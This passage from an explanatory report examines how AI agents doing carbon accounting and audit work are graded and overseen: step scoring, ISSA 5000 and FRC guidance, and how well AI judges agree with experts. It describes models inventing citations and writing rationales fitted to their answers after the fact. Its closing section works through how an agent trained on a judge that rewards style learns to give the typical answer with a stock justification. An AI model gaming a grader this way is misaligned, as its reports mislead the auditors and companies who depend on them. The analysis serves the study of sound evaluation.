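Only 45–75% obeyed mass conservation, the rule that the materials going into a process must weigh the same as the products and waste coming out. For example, if 1 kg of jeans is made from 0.6 kg of denim and 0.1 kg of thread and metal, 0.3 kg is unaccounted for. Mass conservation makes a good property test because disagreements about allocation or boundaries cannot explain the missing material.

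Errors in separate steps can compound or cancel out. If a model overestimates the aluminium in a laptop by 50% and picks a factor that is also 50% too high, its figure for the aluminium will be 2.25 times the correct value. If the factor is instead a third too low, the errors cancel out and the figure is correct. *PCFBench* scores the steps separately partly to expose such cases. The direct estimates may also have benefited from memorization, since companies publish many of these declarations and some could have been in the models' training data.

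These results only partly support grading steps. A reasonably accurate total doesn't show that a model can do the underlying work. But the models got closer to the declared totals when they skipped that work, so a grader who gave credit just for showing steps would prefer the less accurate answer. Credit for steps therefore has to depend on whether they are correct.

Whether the steps are worth the loss of accuracy depends on what the footprint is for. A company that wants to know which of its thousand products to examine first might sensibly use the direct estimate. Trellis gives the example of an electronics manufacturer looking for a lower-carbon supplier for one component. The manufacturer needs a reliable figure for that component, and even a good total for the device could lead it to focus on the wrong part. A direct estimate also has no intermediate figures to update when a supplier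 provides better data.

Grading the steps still requires reference answers that experts may dispute. Experts wrote the labels for *PCFBench*, and they could disagree about how to divide a product into components just as they disagree about its total carbon footprint. The problem is smaller for steps such as finding a quantity in a document, where the answer is on the page.

### Well-explained mistakes

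To give credit for reasons, graders must be able to tell good ones from bad ones. Donaldson and colleagues asked 17 life cycle assessment practitioners, who reported at least five years' experience, to review answers from eleven language models to 22 short tasks, such as factual questions and text summaries. The practitioners submitted 168 reviews without knowing which model had written each answer. They said whether the answer contained anything inaccurate or misleading, then rated its accuracy and its explanation as 1 (poor), 2 (average), 3 (good) or 4 (expert level or better).

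The practitioners found something inaccurate or misleading in 37% of the answers. The models' average scores for explanation still ranged from 2.1 to 3.2, mostly between average and good, and seven of the eleven models scored higher for explanation than for accuracy. Google's Gemma 3 had the lowest accuracy score, 2.11, and the practitioners found problems in more than half of its answers. Its explanations scored 2.67, just below the 2.76 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, one of the two most accurate models.

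The averages don't show how often the same answer was both wrong and well explained. Reviewers could mark an answer as misleading for a single slip, and some did so because of its explanation or layout. Each model received only about 15 reviews on average, and too few answers had more than one reviewer for Donaldson and colleagues to measure agreement. The researchers tested all eleven models without search tools or databases, and newer models have since replaced them, so the 37% is weak evidence about today's agents. The weak link between explanation and accuracy is more worrying, because it may be due as much to how people read as to how the models write.

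Presentation affected the scores. DeepSeek-r1 wrote out its reasoning before answering, and the review platform showed the reasoning and the answer as one continuous text. This confused the reviewers, and the model got the lowest explanation score even though it had shown more of its working than most of the others. A developer who trained an agent on ratings like these might well teach it to write tidier explanations without improving its reasons.

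The practitioners could judge citations more reliably. For tasks that required citations, they marked whether each cited document existed and was relevant. Reviewers can check whether a document exists by looking for it, however well the surrounding paragraph reads. Some models invented up to 40% of their citations.

### What a written reason can show

A language model generates its rationale like the rest of its text, one piece at a time, each following from the text before it. If the model gives a figure first, the rationale has to fit the figure, whatever actually produced it. An agent might use a discount rate of 9% because 9% is common in its training data, then write a sensible paragraph justifying the rate by the company's dependence on one customer. Reasoning that comes before the answer can also omit something that influenced the answer.

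People also give reasons that didn't drive their decisions. An accountant may keep last year's discount rate out of habit and then cite market conditions as the reason. The documentation required by ISA 230 gives the next auditor reasons and evidence to test, even though it can't show what the first auditor was thinking. A reader can likewise check the claims in an agent's rationale without deciding whether it describes how the model reached its answer.

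Another person or program can redo many of the steps, provided that the agent recorded its inputs.

| Step in the record | How to check it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Converting tonnes to kilograms | Calculate it again | Nothing |
| Taking a factor from a database | Open the same version of the database | Whether the entry suits the material |
| Filling in March's electricity use | Apply the recorded rule to the same bills | Whether the rule was reasonable |
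| Splitting the winery's emissions by mass | Recalculate by value and with a credit | Which method to use |

Rerunning an agent can also test the reason it gives. Suppose an agent reports that it chose the emission factor for recycled aluminium because the word "recycled" is on the invoice. A tester can run the agent ten times with that word on the invoice and ten times with it deleted, since the answers vary between runs. If the agent picks recycled aluminium nine times out of ten either way, the word didn't decide its choice. The test takes little effort, and a grader can use it without knowing which factor is correct.

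Rerunning shows how much the choice between mass and value affects the result, but not which one to use. In the winery, the choice moves the footprint from 1.00 to 1.24 kg. Seeing both figures informs a reader much better than seeing either alone, but the company still has to publish one of them. One improvement Dumit lists in his AI Engineer talk is teaching the agent to draw such decisions out of the user.

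## The view that an accountable person must make the judgement

Regulators and professional bodies insist that a person decide which of the winery's figures to publish and answer for the choice. They argue that readers can reasonably accept a contested judgement when someone qualified has examined it, had no stake in the result, and would face consequences for careless work. They don't claim that this person will find the one correct footprint.

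A company's managers are accountable for the figures in its sustainability report, and an independent practitioner is accountable for the assurance conclusion. Agents can do some of the work for either, but most of the detailed rules concern the practitioner.

### What a signature adds

Suppose the winery's managers earn a bonus if the footprint is below 1.1 kg CO2e per kilogram of wine. Only the split by mass gives a figure that low, so their preference for it is very weak evidence that the method is reasonable. A reader has better evidence if a practitioner with no bonus at stake also finds it reasonable, even if one of her colleagues would have split by value.

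A practitioner who signs a report carelessly can be fined, barred from practising or ordered to pay damages. Courts generally ask whether an auditor was as careful as a competent auditor would have been, not whether an estimate later proved right. This standard suits questions without a correct answer, because a person can be liable for ignoring evidence but not for choosing one of two defensible methods.

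Liability also gives firms a reason to check their tools. For example, if testing an agent properly costs an audit firm 50,000 euros and cuts the chance of a 2 million euro claim from 5% to 1%, the expected saving is 4% of 2 million, or 80,000 euros, so the testing saves more than it costs. A software vendor whose contract excludes such claims has much less reason to pay for it.

The signatory must also have approached the work with professional scepticism, which means keeping a questioning mind, watching for signs of error or fraud, and assessing evidence critically. IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025) gives an example in which managers say a company's emissions and waste fell from the previous year because a lockdown during a disease outbreak cut production. This sounds plausible, but the company makes tinned and dry foods, which people probably bought more of during a lockdown.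 A member of the assurance team suggests checking the sales records before going back to the managers, and the records show that sales rose. The team then plans to ask how the company sold more while producing less, and to check whether it had large stocks left from the year before.

An agent drafting the report could easily have repeated the managers' explanation and cited their email. It could also have checked the sales records if somebody had thought to ask. The standard requires a person to make sure that somebody asks for such checks.

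### What ISSA 5000 asks of the practitioner

ISSA 5000 is the IAASB's general standard for assurance on sustainability information. Malaysia has adopted it, in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025). It takes effect for reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, so it would first apply to the 2027 report of a company with a calendar financial year. It covers both limited assurance and the stricter reasonable assurance. The accompanying ethics and independence rules apply to all sustainability assurance practitioners, whether or not they are accountants, according to IAASB and IESBA's *ISSA 5000 and IESSA* (2025).

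ISSA 5000 places most of the responsibility on an "engagement leader", the partner or other individual who answers for the work and the report. This person needs training and practical experience in assurance, and enough knowledge of sustainability "to accept responsibility for the conclusions reached". The leader must also belong to a firm whose quality management system meets the international standard ISQM 1 or an equally demanding one.

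The leader can delegate much of the work but must meet some requirements personally. IAASB explains that these are the ones the standard introduces with "the engagement leader shall", though others can supply information. Where the wording is "shall take responsibility for", the leader can assign the task, then direct, supervise and review the people who do it. The leader must personally review the papers on significant and contentious judgements. For the winery, the leader could leave the unit conversions to others but would have to review the papers on allocation if that choice mattered to the result.

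The leader must be involved throughout, rather than only signing at the end, to have a basis for deciding whether the significant judgements were appropriate. The IAASB suggests that a leader can demonstrate this involvement by running the planning meetings, agreeing what counts as material, and commenting on the company's drafts.

In one of the guide's examples, a mining company leaves a new copper mine out of its report because the mine has only just opened and is tiny compared with the company's platinum and gold operations. The practitioner disagrees, because the mine is in a fragile ecosystem close to an indigenous community, and asks the managers to report its effects. This decision takes judgement, since no threshold in tonnes or euros settles it. Another practitioner might have accepted the omission, but would have had to defend that decision.

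Under ISSA 5000, an AI agent is neither a team member nor an outside expert, because the standard defines the team as individuals and an outside expert as an individual or organisation. An agent counts as a technological resource, and the leader must take responsibility for using such resources appropriately. A practitioner who relies on a human expert must evaluate the expert's competence and objectivity, and whether the methods, assumptions and source data were reasonable. As worded, these tests don't apply to software, but they would be sensible for an agent that has chosen an allocation method.

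### Three risks, and how errors grow

The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), has published the most detailed account of how accountability should work when agents carry out audit steps. Its announcement, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), states that "the human auditor is always accountable". The FRC says it was recording good practice, not responding to failures it had found.

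The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) is for the central teams that build tools inside audit firms. It divides the risks to audit quality into three:

- Deficient output: the tool gets something wrong. It might invent information, omit or distort it, reason badly, or contradict itself.
- Misuse of output: the output is fine, but an auditor misreads it. For example, a tool summarises the leases in a set of contracts, and the auditor takes this for a summary of the whole contracts and misses an obligation that belongs in the accounts.
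- Non-compliant methodology: the tool works and the staff use it as instructed, but the firm's instructions don't meet auditing standards.

The last and least obvious risk is that a firm will overestimate how much it knows by counting an AI tool's work as full audit tests. The tool can read all 1,000 of a company's contracts, while an auditor might test only 60, but the tool's reading of each contract may be much weaker evidence than the auditor's test.

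Agents chain many components together, and the FRC describes three ways a chain can go wrong. Amplification occurs when a later step magnifies a small error. In a hypothetical carbon accounting case, an agent slightly misjudges one type of plastic, then applies the same judgement to 400 similar purchases. Information distortion can occur even if each component does its job. For example, a supplier might write that "perhaps 40%" of its electricity was renewable, the next component records 40%, and a later summary mentions only that the supplier uses renewable power. Interface errors occur when one component misinterprets another's output, such as reading a figure in tonnes as kilograms.

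The language model that coordinates an agent's work can also deviate from the goal. Models can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the system may have to shorten its instructions repeatedly during a long task, and the meaning can change slightly each time. For example, "count all vehicles except leased ones" might become "count all vehicles".

### Four groups of safeguards

The FRC sorts the remedies for deficient output into four groups. The first, system design, includes splitting a task into smaller ones, having a second model review the work, setting fixed rules for what each component may output, and adding points where a person must approve the next step.

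Next, the firm certifies the tool before staff rely on it. It examines the tool's prompts, information sources and structure, and tests its outputs on ordinary cases, unusual cases and known weak spots. The FRC assumes that a firm certifies a tool for a particular use, so approval for summarising minutes wouldn't cover valuing a factory. A firm may certify the tool again after a significant update, when problems appear, or after a certain time.

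Staff education and governance cover when to use the tool, who may write its prompts, and how to resist automation bias. The remaining group is human review of the final output and oversight at set points while an agent runs. Reviewers need enough expertise to notice a problem, and may have to form their own view before comparing it with the tool's output.

Firms can rely less on one of these safeguards when the others are strong. Lighter review may be enough if a tool does well in testing and staff have little scope to misuse it. Central testing is less informative when auditors write their own prompts, so someone should review the output more closely.

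### A tool that chooses which contracts to test

One of the FRC's two worked examples concerns revenue. Auditors test a sample of customer contracts to check that the company has recorded its revenue properly. A hypothetical firm builds a tool to pick out the riskier contracts for that sample:

1. A component divides each contract into passages and gives each a fixed label, so that later steps can cite them.
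2. A language model extracts content that may indicate risk. Some indicators are unambiguous, such as a refund clause or a contract length over a set limit.
3. The model evaluates the rest, using a separate prompt for each indicator. For example, it considers whether the customer gains control of the goods or services over time.
4. A calculator weights the indicators and adds them up into a risk score.
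5. The auditor tests every contract that scores above a threshold, and can see which indicators raised its score.

The model is instructed to ask a person when it has low confidence in an extraction or evaluation. Otherwise, nobody checks each contract's classification. The auditor only considers whether the overall result fits what the team knows about the company, and watches during testing for signs that the tool has missed something.

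This method could fail if the model misses a risk factor. Suppose a refund clause scores 2 points, a long contract 1, and doubt about when control transfers 3, and the threshold for testing is 4. A contract with a refund clause and doubtful timing scores 5, so the auditor tests it. If the model overlooks the timing, the score falls to 2 and the contract drops out of the sample. A threshold of 1 would catch it, but would also add every contract whose only risk factor is a refund clause.

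Firms therefore have to set the threshold with the tool's error rate in mind. In the FRC's example, technical specialists help set the weights, and the certification team tests each prompt separately and then the whole tool on varied contracts, including deliberately ambiguous ones. The main methodology risk is that the firm overestimates how well the tool finds risky contracts and so does too little other work on revenue.

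The reviewer has much more to do in the other example. A tool summarises a company's board minutes, but the auditor still has to read the minutes to check that the summary is complete and accurate. The hypothetical firm considered a more complex tool that might not need this check, but doubted that current models were consistent enough.

### Independence, the American guidance and what is binding

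An auditor's agent that reads all of a client's contracts may find information the client's managers would want, such as which customers get the best terms. The FRC published guidance on this in November 2026. According to Umesh (2026), in *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence*, sharing such findings can threaten an auditor's integrity, objectivity or independence, especially if the work behind them wasn't part of the audit. The guidance also covers auditors who give a client access to the technology. In carbon accounting, for example, if an assurance firm's agent suggests a better emission factor and the company adopts it, the firm may end up checking its own work the following year.

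The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the US accountants' professional body, issued a practice aid in October 2026 with one section on the client's use of AI in financial reporting and another on the auditor's own tools. Bacudo (2026), in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*, reports that auditors should find out early how far a company relies on AI. The partner in charge should understand the tools the team uses, confirm that the firm has approved them, and make sure staff use them correctly.

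The FRC and the AICPA agree that the auditor remains responsible, but they write for different readers. The FRC's March guidance is for people who build tools, and covers how systems fail and how to test them. The AICPA writes for auditors working on a particular client. It also covers what to do when the client's AI agent produced the figures under audit, which the March guidance largely leaves out. Sustainability assurers will often face this situation, but Bacudo reports that more detailed material on assessing the risk of misstatement and evaluating evidence in such cases is still to come.

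None of this guidance creates new legal duties. The obligations come from the standards behind it.

| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| UK auditing and quality management standards | Binding on UK auditors and their firms |
| FRC's Ethical Standard | Binding; the November guidance helps auditors apply it |
| FRC's March guidance on AI | Not binding |
| AICPA's practice aid | Not binding; existing US auditing standards apply |
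| ISSA 5000 | Binding where a country requires it, and on anyone who claims to have followed it |

The UK version of ISSA 5000 is voluntary for now, according to MHA's *Looking forward to ISSA (UK) 5000*, though the FRC expects it to become part of the UK's future framework. US auditors have to judge AI tools under the existing literature rather than wait for a separate standard, as CalCPA's *AI standard setting regulation in audit part 1* explains.

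Guidance can still matter a great deal in a dispute. The law firm DAC Beachcroft expects FRC investigators to ask why a firm chose a tool, how it tested the tool, how far the team used it, how the team reviewed the output, and why it trusted the result. Ignoring the guidance breaks no rule, but a firm that did so might struggle to answer these questions.

### The case against relying on accountability

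If an agent has matched 300 purchases to the wrong plastic, a partner's signature on the report doesn't correct the total. Liability might encourage more care, but only if mistakes are found. Hardly anyone recalculates a footprint, so its errors are much less likely to be found than those in a clean audit of a company that collapses a year later.

Human judgements vary too, as the auditors' did in the materiality experiment. Another qualified, independent practitioner might have signed off a different figure, so it seems odd to distrust an agent for variation that the profession tolerates among its members. Rapps (2026), in *How skepticism toward AI may improve audit quality*, calls this a double standard, but thinks the profession's suspicion of AI could make the whole audit more transparent.

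The signature may also be nominal. If an agent makes 10,000 matches, spending one minute on each would take the practitioner 167 hours, or about four working weeks, and such a brief check would not catch much. In practice she will look at a few dozen and sign. If something goes wrong, she takes the blame for decisions she never saw, made by a tool her firm chose. The FRC's contract example strengthens this objection because it explicitly allows the tool to classify contracts without anyone checking each one.

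### Testing the tool before anyone signs

Supporters of accountability can reply that partners have always signed for junior staff's work without checking every line, relying on training, supervision and a review of the difficult points. ISSA 5000 requires the leader to examine significant judgements, not every calculation. With an agent, certification partly takes the place of training and supervision. In the contract example, people don't normally review the tool's classifications one by one, so the FRC treats its performance in testing as a good guide to its performance in use.

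The FRC accepts that a firm may tolerate more errors from a tool if the audit as a whole becomes more reliable. Suppose 10 of a company's 1,000 contracts contain a serious problem. An auditor who tests 100 at random will find one of them on average. If a tool picks out 100 contracts that include seven of the ten, the auditor will find all seven, assuming the tests themselves work. The audit is more reliable even though the tool missed three. The gain would be smaller in practice, because auditors already tend to sample riskier contracts.

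This is a good answer to the charge that signatures are nominal, provided that the testing is thorough. But it means the signatory can't vouch that she agreed with each decision, only that she had good reason to trust the process and personally examined the most important judgements. The rules also leave open the empirical question of whether reviewers like her notice errors that look plausible.

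The comparison with junior staff has limits, however, because a tool that misreads refund clauses could affect every audit the firm does, whereas a junior who misunderstands them affects only her own clients. The firm that certifies the tool also saves money by using it. The FRC reviewed how the six largest firms certify new audit technology and published the review along with its first AI guidance (FRC, 2025). According to the audit software vendor DataSnipper, it planned another review for later in 2026, on generative AI at the eight largest firms.

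Certification also needs a standard to test against. A tester can count the refund clauses a tool missed because the clauses are in the contracts. If the tool fills gaps in electricity records or picks discount rates, the tester first has to decide what counts as a deficient answer, using an answer key, a practice range or a check on the steps. The FRC acknowledges that many tests will be qualitative and suggests structured criteria to reduce bias and inconsistency. It leaves the firm to decide how many deficiencies are too many, so the people who certify the tool have to make a contestable judgement themselves.

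## Can an AI judge stand in for experts who disagree?

It takes an expert to decide whether the justification for a discount rate fits the company, and experts are slow and expensive. Evaluators therefore give much of this reading to an AI judge, a language model that scores another system's output, usually against a rubric (written criteria with a description of what earns each score). Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, estimate that a cheap model can make 19,500 comparisons between long answers in under an hour for less than $7, and that the same work would take people about 100 days and cost about $82,000.

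The evaluator then has to show that the judge's scores are trustworthy. Normally, several people rate a sample of outputs, and the evaluator combines their ratings into one "gold label" per output, often by majority vote. If the judge's ratings match these labels often enough, the evaluator uses the judge to score thousands of outputs that no expert has read.

### How kappa corrects for luck

A judge can match an expert often just because most outputs deserve the same rating. Suppose an expert and an AI judge each review 100 rationales for choosing an emission factor, and each passes 90 of them. Both pass the same 82 and both fail the same 2, so they agree on 84%. But two raters who each passed 90% at random would agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. Kappa measures how much of the agreement beyond chance the raters achieved:

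kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11, which is barely better than chance. If each rater had passed 50 rationales and they had still agreed on 84%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.68. For rubrics with several grades, researchers often use weighted kappa, which penalises small disagreements less than large ones.

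Kappa removes luck, but it still counts every remaining disagreement against the raters, including those where an expert could defend either rating.

### What a forced choice hides

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem. Most rating forms use forced choice, where the rater must pick one option. The paper compares this with response sets, where the rater marks every option that seems reasonable.

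If ten experts had to choose whether the invented winery should divide its emissions by mass or by value, seven might pick value and three mass. This could be a real dispute, in which seven experts accept only value and three accept only mass. But the experts would give the same answers if all ten accepted both methods, and seven slightly preferred value while three slightly preferred mass.

An evaluator can combine the ratings in four ways. If all ten experts accept both methods, the results are:

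| Rating form | What the evaluator keeps | Result for the winery |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | The majority's option | Value |
| Forced choice | The share choosing each option | Mass 30%, value 70% |
| Response set | The most common set | Mass and value |
| Response set | The share accepting each option | Mass 100%, value 100% |

Suppose the evaluator has to choose between two AI judges. Judge A accepts only a split by value. Judge B accepts a split by value or by mass, and answers "mass" if it has to pick one. Only judge A matches the majority's forced choice, so the usual method selects judge A.

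With response sets, the evaluator can instead compare the share of experts who accept each option with the share of the judge's answers that accept it, and add up the squared differences. A lower total means the judge is closer to the experts.

| What the experts accept | Error of judge A | Error of judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Seven accept only value, three only mass | 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 | 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 |
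| All ten accept both | 1² + 0² = 1.00 | 0² + 0² = 0.00 |

Judge A is the better choice if the experts really disagree. If they accept both methods, judge A will wrongly reject every footprint split by mass. The evaluator can't tell from the forced-choice ratings which is the case.

Guerdan and colleagues express the general problem as an equation:

recorded answers = F × E × θ

θ gives the share of experts who hold each possible set of acceptable answers. E describes careless errors, such as overlooking an option, and F describes how people pick one answer when they accept several. Unless the form has an option for every possible set, infinitely many values of θ can produce the same recorded answers.

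The effect can change whether an agent's estimate passes. Suppose 40% of experts call the estimate "acceptable" and 60% call it "unacceptable", but 30% of those who chose "unacceptable" would also have marked "acceptable" if the form had allowed both answers. Then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 58% of the experts accept the estimate. If an estimate passes when at least half of the experts accept it, this one should pass, but it would fail on the forced-choice result of 40%.

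### How much worse the chosen judge can be

Guerdan and colleagues tested measures of agreement on 11 existing rating tasks, such as whether a summary is fluent or consistent with its source. They used each measure to select a judge, then checked how well that judge decided which outputs to block and estimated what share of outputs have a given property.

In the paper's final version, which covers nine commercial models, judges selected by the standard method performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets, though on some tasks both methods chose the same judge. The first version, titled *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, reported 34%, based on five models rating whether comments were toxic.

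Choosing an AI judge by a forced-choice measure can lead to large errors. In one task, OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on such a measure for judging whether summaries were fluent, but its error in estimating the share of fluent summaries was 28 percentage points larger than that of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The size of these effects is less certain than their direction. The existing datasets contained only forced-choice ratings from people, so Guerdan and colleagues had to simulate which other answers the raters would have accepted. They based the range of their simulations on AI judges, which they could test both with forced-choice forms and with forms that allowed several answers. Experts in carbon accounting might accept second answers more or less often than the simulations assumed. The method also works only for a fixed list of options, so it doesn't directly cover a judge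 that gives marks from 1 to 100.

The simplest remedy is to add an option such as "both acceptable" and tell raters exactly when to use it. Where that isn't possible, the evaluator can collect response sets. An evaluator who already has many forced-choice ratings doesn't need to start again, because in the simulations, collecting both forced-choice ratings and response sets for about 100 items recovered most of the benefit. At ten minutes an item, that would take each expert around 17 hours, which is a modest amount of time for a judge that will score thousands of footprints.

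### The audit of GAUGE's judge

GAUGE, the company valuation benchmark, relies on an AI judge for the criteria that most affect its ranking of agents, so Lu and colleagues had good reason to check it. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the workbook, memo and list of assumptions, and must cite the cells that support each grade. It votes five times on each criterion, and the majority grade counts, with ties going to the lower grade.

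Repeated votes are a sensible precaution because AI judges can score the same text differently from one run to the next. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) measured this problem across several language tasks in *Rating Roulette*. When Lu and colleagues ran the five-vote procedure twice on the same work, only 2.2% of the grades changed.

Three experts graded 460 cases. The judge matched their consensus on 86.7% of cases (weighted kappa 0.81), while the experts agreed with one another on 89.4% (weighted kappa 0.85). Lu and colleagues conclude that the judge is nearly as close to the consensus as the experts are to each other.

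That comparison makes the judge look slightly better than it is, because a vote among three experts removes some of their individual mistakes, so the consensus is usually easier to match than another individual. Suppose every grade is a pass or a fail and the consensus is a majority vote. If the experts disagreed only because of independent mistakes, a fourth expert of the same quality would match the consensus about 94% of the time. If they disagreed only on cases that split the profession evenly, the figure would be about 89%. On these assumptions, the judge is roughly 3 to 7 percentage points behind a human expert. Lu and colleagues could settle the question by comparing each expert with the consensus of the others.

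The judge matched the consensus most often on criteria close to mechanical checks (91.2% of the time), and less often on assumptions (85.0%) and valuation (82.9%). Agreement between analysts' own spreadsheets falls in much the same way, so the judge is least reliable on the questions where evaluators most need a substitute for experts.

Lu and colleagues also had a model from a competing company, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, regrade 96 workbooks by eight agents. It gave exactly the same grade on 73.5% of criteria and was stricter overall, lowering scores on the judged criteria by 5 points. The reduction was about the same whichever company made the agent. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.857, which for eight agents means about two of the 28 pairs changed order. GPT-5.6-sol also ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first, above itself.

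This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on a judge favouring its own maker's models. The scores are less reliable. A buyer can use either judge to find out which agent is better, but a buyer who requires a minimum score might accept an agent under Claude Opus 4.8 and reject it under GPT-5.6-sol.

### Weather reports and legal reasons

Meteorologists agree with one another much less than GAUGE's experts do, according to *Zephyrus-R1* (2026). Yu, Fisher and colleagues trained agents to write weather reports and needed a judge to compare each report with one from the US National Weather Service. To audit the judges, they took 100 claims from both kinds of report and asked three meteorologists whether the other report supported, refuted or was neutral about each claim. The meteorologists didn't know which reports a model had written.

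Pairs of meteorologists gave the same label to between 46% and 57% of the claims, with an average of 50%. GPT-OSS-120B, the model that Yu and colleagues used as a judge in training, agreed with individual meteorologists on 37%, 63% and 57% of the claims, with an average of 52%. The judge therefore agreed with the experts about as often as they agreed with each other, but agreement was poor in both cases.

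Few of the disagreements between AI judges and experts were between "supported" and "refuted". Most involved "neutral", which suggests that the raters set different thresholds for "supported". The AI judges' thresholds also seemed to differ from one another. With "supported" scored as 1, "neutral" as 0 and "refuted" as −1, the average score on the 100 claims was 0.05 for GPT-OSS, 0.29 for Mistral Small and 0.57 for Gemma 3. A developer could therefore make the same reports look much more accurate by changing the judge.

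If meteorologists agree only half the time on whether one weather report supports a sentence in another, accountants may not agree much more often on whether a supplier's statement about renewable power supports a claim in a sustainability report. This matters because checking claims against their sources, as Watershed does with its drafts, looks like one of the easier jobs to automate.

A study of legal reasoning gave a less encouraging result. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) examined ten cases in which the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. Two automated methods and a legal expert each picked out passages that might explain the outcome of each case, giving 30 sets. A second expert judged whether each set supported the court's finding and whether it was sufficient to reach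 it. Three open models then answered the same questions.

Kappa between the models and the second expert ranged from −0.23, worse than chance, to 0.40. Llama 3.1 had the highest value, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.05 to 0.71, so its true agreement might be barely better than chance or quite good. Showing the models examples of the expert's decisions helped Gemma 2 judge sufficiency but made Llama slightly worse.

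Namazov and colleagues conclude that current open models aren't reliable enough to judge legal reasons. That is fair for the models they tested, but those are much older than the best models of December 2026. The study also used only one expert as the standard, and without a second person's answers to the same questions, we can't tell how much of the disagreement came from the models and how much from that expert's own view of what counts as sufficient.

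| Study | What the judge assessed | Kappa, judge and experts | Kappa among experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Company valuations | 0.81 (weighted) | 0.85 (weighted) |
| Yu and colleagues | Claims in weather reports | 0.10 to 0.35 | 0.21 to 0.31 |
| Namazov and colleagues | Reasons for legal outcomes | −0.23 to 0.40 | Not measured |

The weighted values aren't directly comparable with the others, and the tasks differ too. GAUGE's higher agreement may be partly due to its written description of each grade. If so, the rubric is as important as the model, but experts also agree partly because the rubric already settles some of the questions that are open to dispute.

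### What agreement with a consensus proves

If a judge matches a panel of experts, an evaluator can expect it to give roughly the panel's verdicts at a tiny fraction of the cost. That match doesn't show that the verdicts are right. A judge that copied the panel perfectly would repeat any mistake its members shared, and one that favoured a better method than the panel did would score worse on agreement.

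An overall agreement rate can also hide a judge's failure on the cases where experts disagree. Suppose the experts agree on 80 of 100 rationales and split on the other 20. A judge that matches the consensus on all 80 but on only 7 of the 20 still scores 87%. Evaluators should report agreement separately for unanimous and split cases. A judge that does well on the unanimous cases can take over most of the experts' reading.

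When experts are split, even perfect agreement with the majority may be undesirable. If six of ten experts accept a method and four reject it, a judge that always follows the majority will pass the method without showing that the experts disagreed. The judge would be more useful if it reported the disagreement and sent the case to a person, with the reasons on each side.

### Tests for rewarding style

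Some tests of an AI judge don't require experts to agree. Feng and colleagues show a judge the same two answers in both orders and count how often its preference changes. They also look for circular preferences, where a judge ranks answer A above B, B above C, and C above A.

Thirteen models judged pairs of answers shown in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent, contradicted itself on 7% of pairs when the answers came from models of very different ability, and on 25% when one model had written all the answers, so that they were closer in quality. People's verdicts conflicted on 14.5% and 33% of pairs respectively, but different people saw the two orders, so those figures also include disagreement between people. The models' contradictions fell by about 16% when the judge wrote a rubric once for each question and applied it to every pair.

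However, a judge that always picks the longer answer would pass both tests perfectly, because its choices wouldn't depend on the order of the answers and its rankings would never be circular. Feng and colleagues did find that less consistent judges made more mistakes on LLMBar, a benchmark whose harder pairs match a correct answer with a wrong one written to look appealing. Consistency is therefore a useful first screen, but directly detecting a judge that rewards appearance requires a test like LLMBar.

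Human ratings can't be relied on to reveal when an AI judge is influenced by how an answer is presented, because experts may be influenced by it too. The life cycle assessment practitioners who reviewed answers for Donaldson and colleagues gave a model low marks for explanation partly because of how the platform displayed the model's text.

Evaluators could adapt a technique that Yu and colleagues used to develop their rubric. They had a model paraphrase 100 real weather reports faithfully and corrupt another 100 by removing claims or inserting claims from an unrelated report. The model also paraphrased the corrupted reports, so that style wouldn't distinguish them from the faithful ones. Yu and colleagues then kept the rubric that best separated the two sets.

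For carbon accounting, an evaluator could take a sound memo and plant an error that no expert would defend, such as reading tonnes as kilograms. A writer would then produce a plain and a polished version of both memos without changing their content. The judge might give these invented scores:

| | Plain | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| Sound memo | 70 | 82 |
| Memo with the planted error | 60 | 74 |

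The error lowers a memo's score by 8 to 10 points, while polish raises it by 12 to 14. The polished memo with the error therefore scores higher than the plain memo without it, so this judge would be unsafe for grading and even less safe as a training target. Testing only the two plain memos would not have revealed this, because the judge ranks those correctly.

Planted errors of this sort work for facts, but it is harder to test whether a judge detects a reason that doesn't fit the case. An evaluator could take a well-written paragraph that justifies a 9% discount rate by a company's dependence on one customer and move it into the valuation of a company with thousands of customers. The paragraph would read just as well but no longer match the accounts. If the judge's score barely falls, the judge is giving credit for how the reason sounds, even though it doesn't fit the company.

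## Do trained systems learn judgement or only what it looks like?

An AI judge that rewards well-written reasons for a wrong valuation will misgrade some agents. If a developer trains an agent on that judge's scores, the agent will learn to write more reasons like these. The danger is that its answers will look like an expert's but won't be based on the facts of the case.

### Why the typical answer pays

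In reinforcement learning, a common way to train models, the model attempts a task several times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the grader can't tell a derived answer from a typical one, both get the same score, so training doesn't favour the derived one.

The typical answer is also easier to produce. In the invented industry where discount rates run from 7% to 11%, suppose a grader gives 6 points for a rate inside the range and 4 for a well-written paragraph that justifies it. An agent can get 10 points every time by answering 9% and adding a stock paragraph about competition. If it instead works out the rate from the company's accounts, it gets 10 points when the rate is inside the range, but only 4 if it misreads the debt and ends up outside. If a share s of its derived rates are inside the range,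 its average reward is 4 + 6s, which is below 10 unless all of them are.

Now suppose the grader compares a share q of the paragraphs with the accounts, and deducts L points from any stock paragraph it finds. Deriving the rate pays better when:

L × q > 6 × (1 − s)

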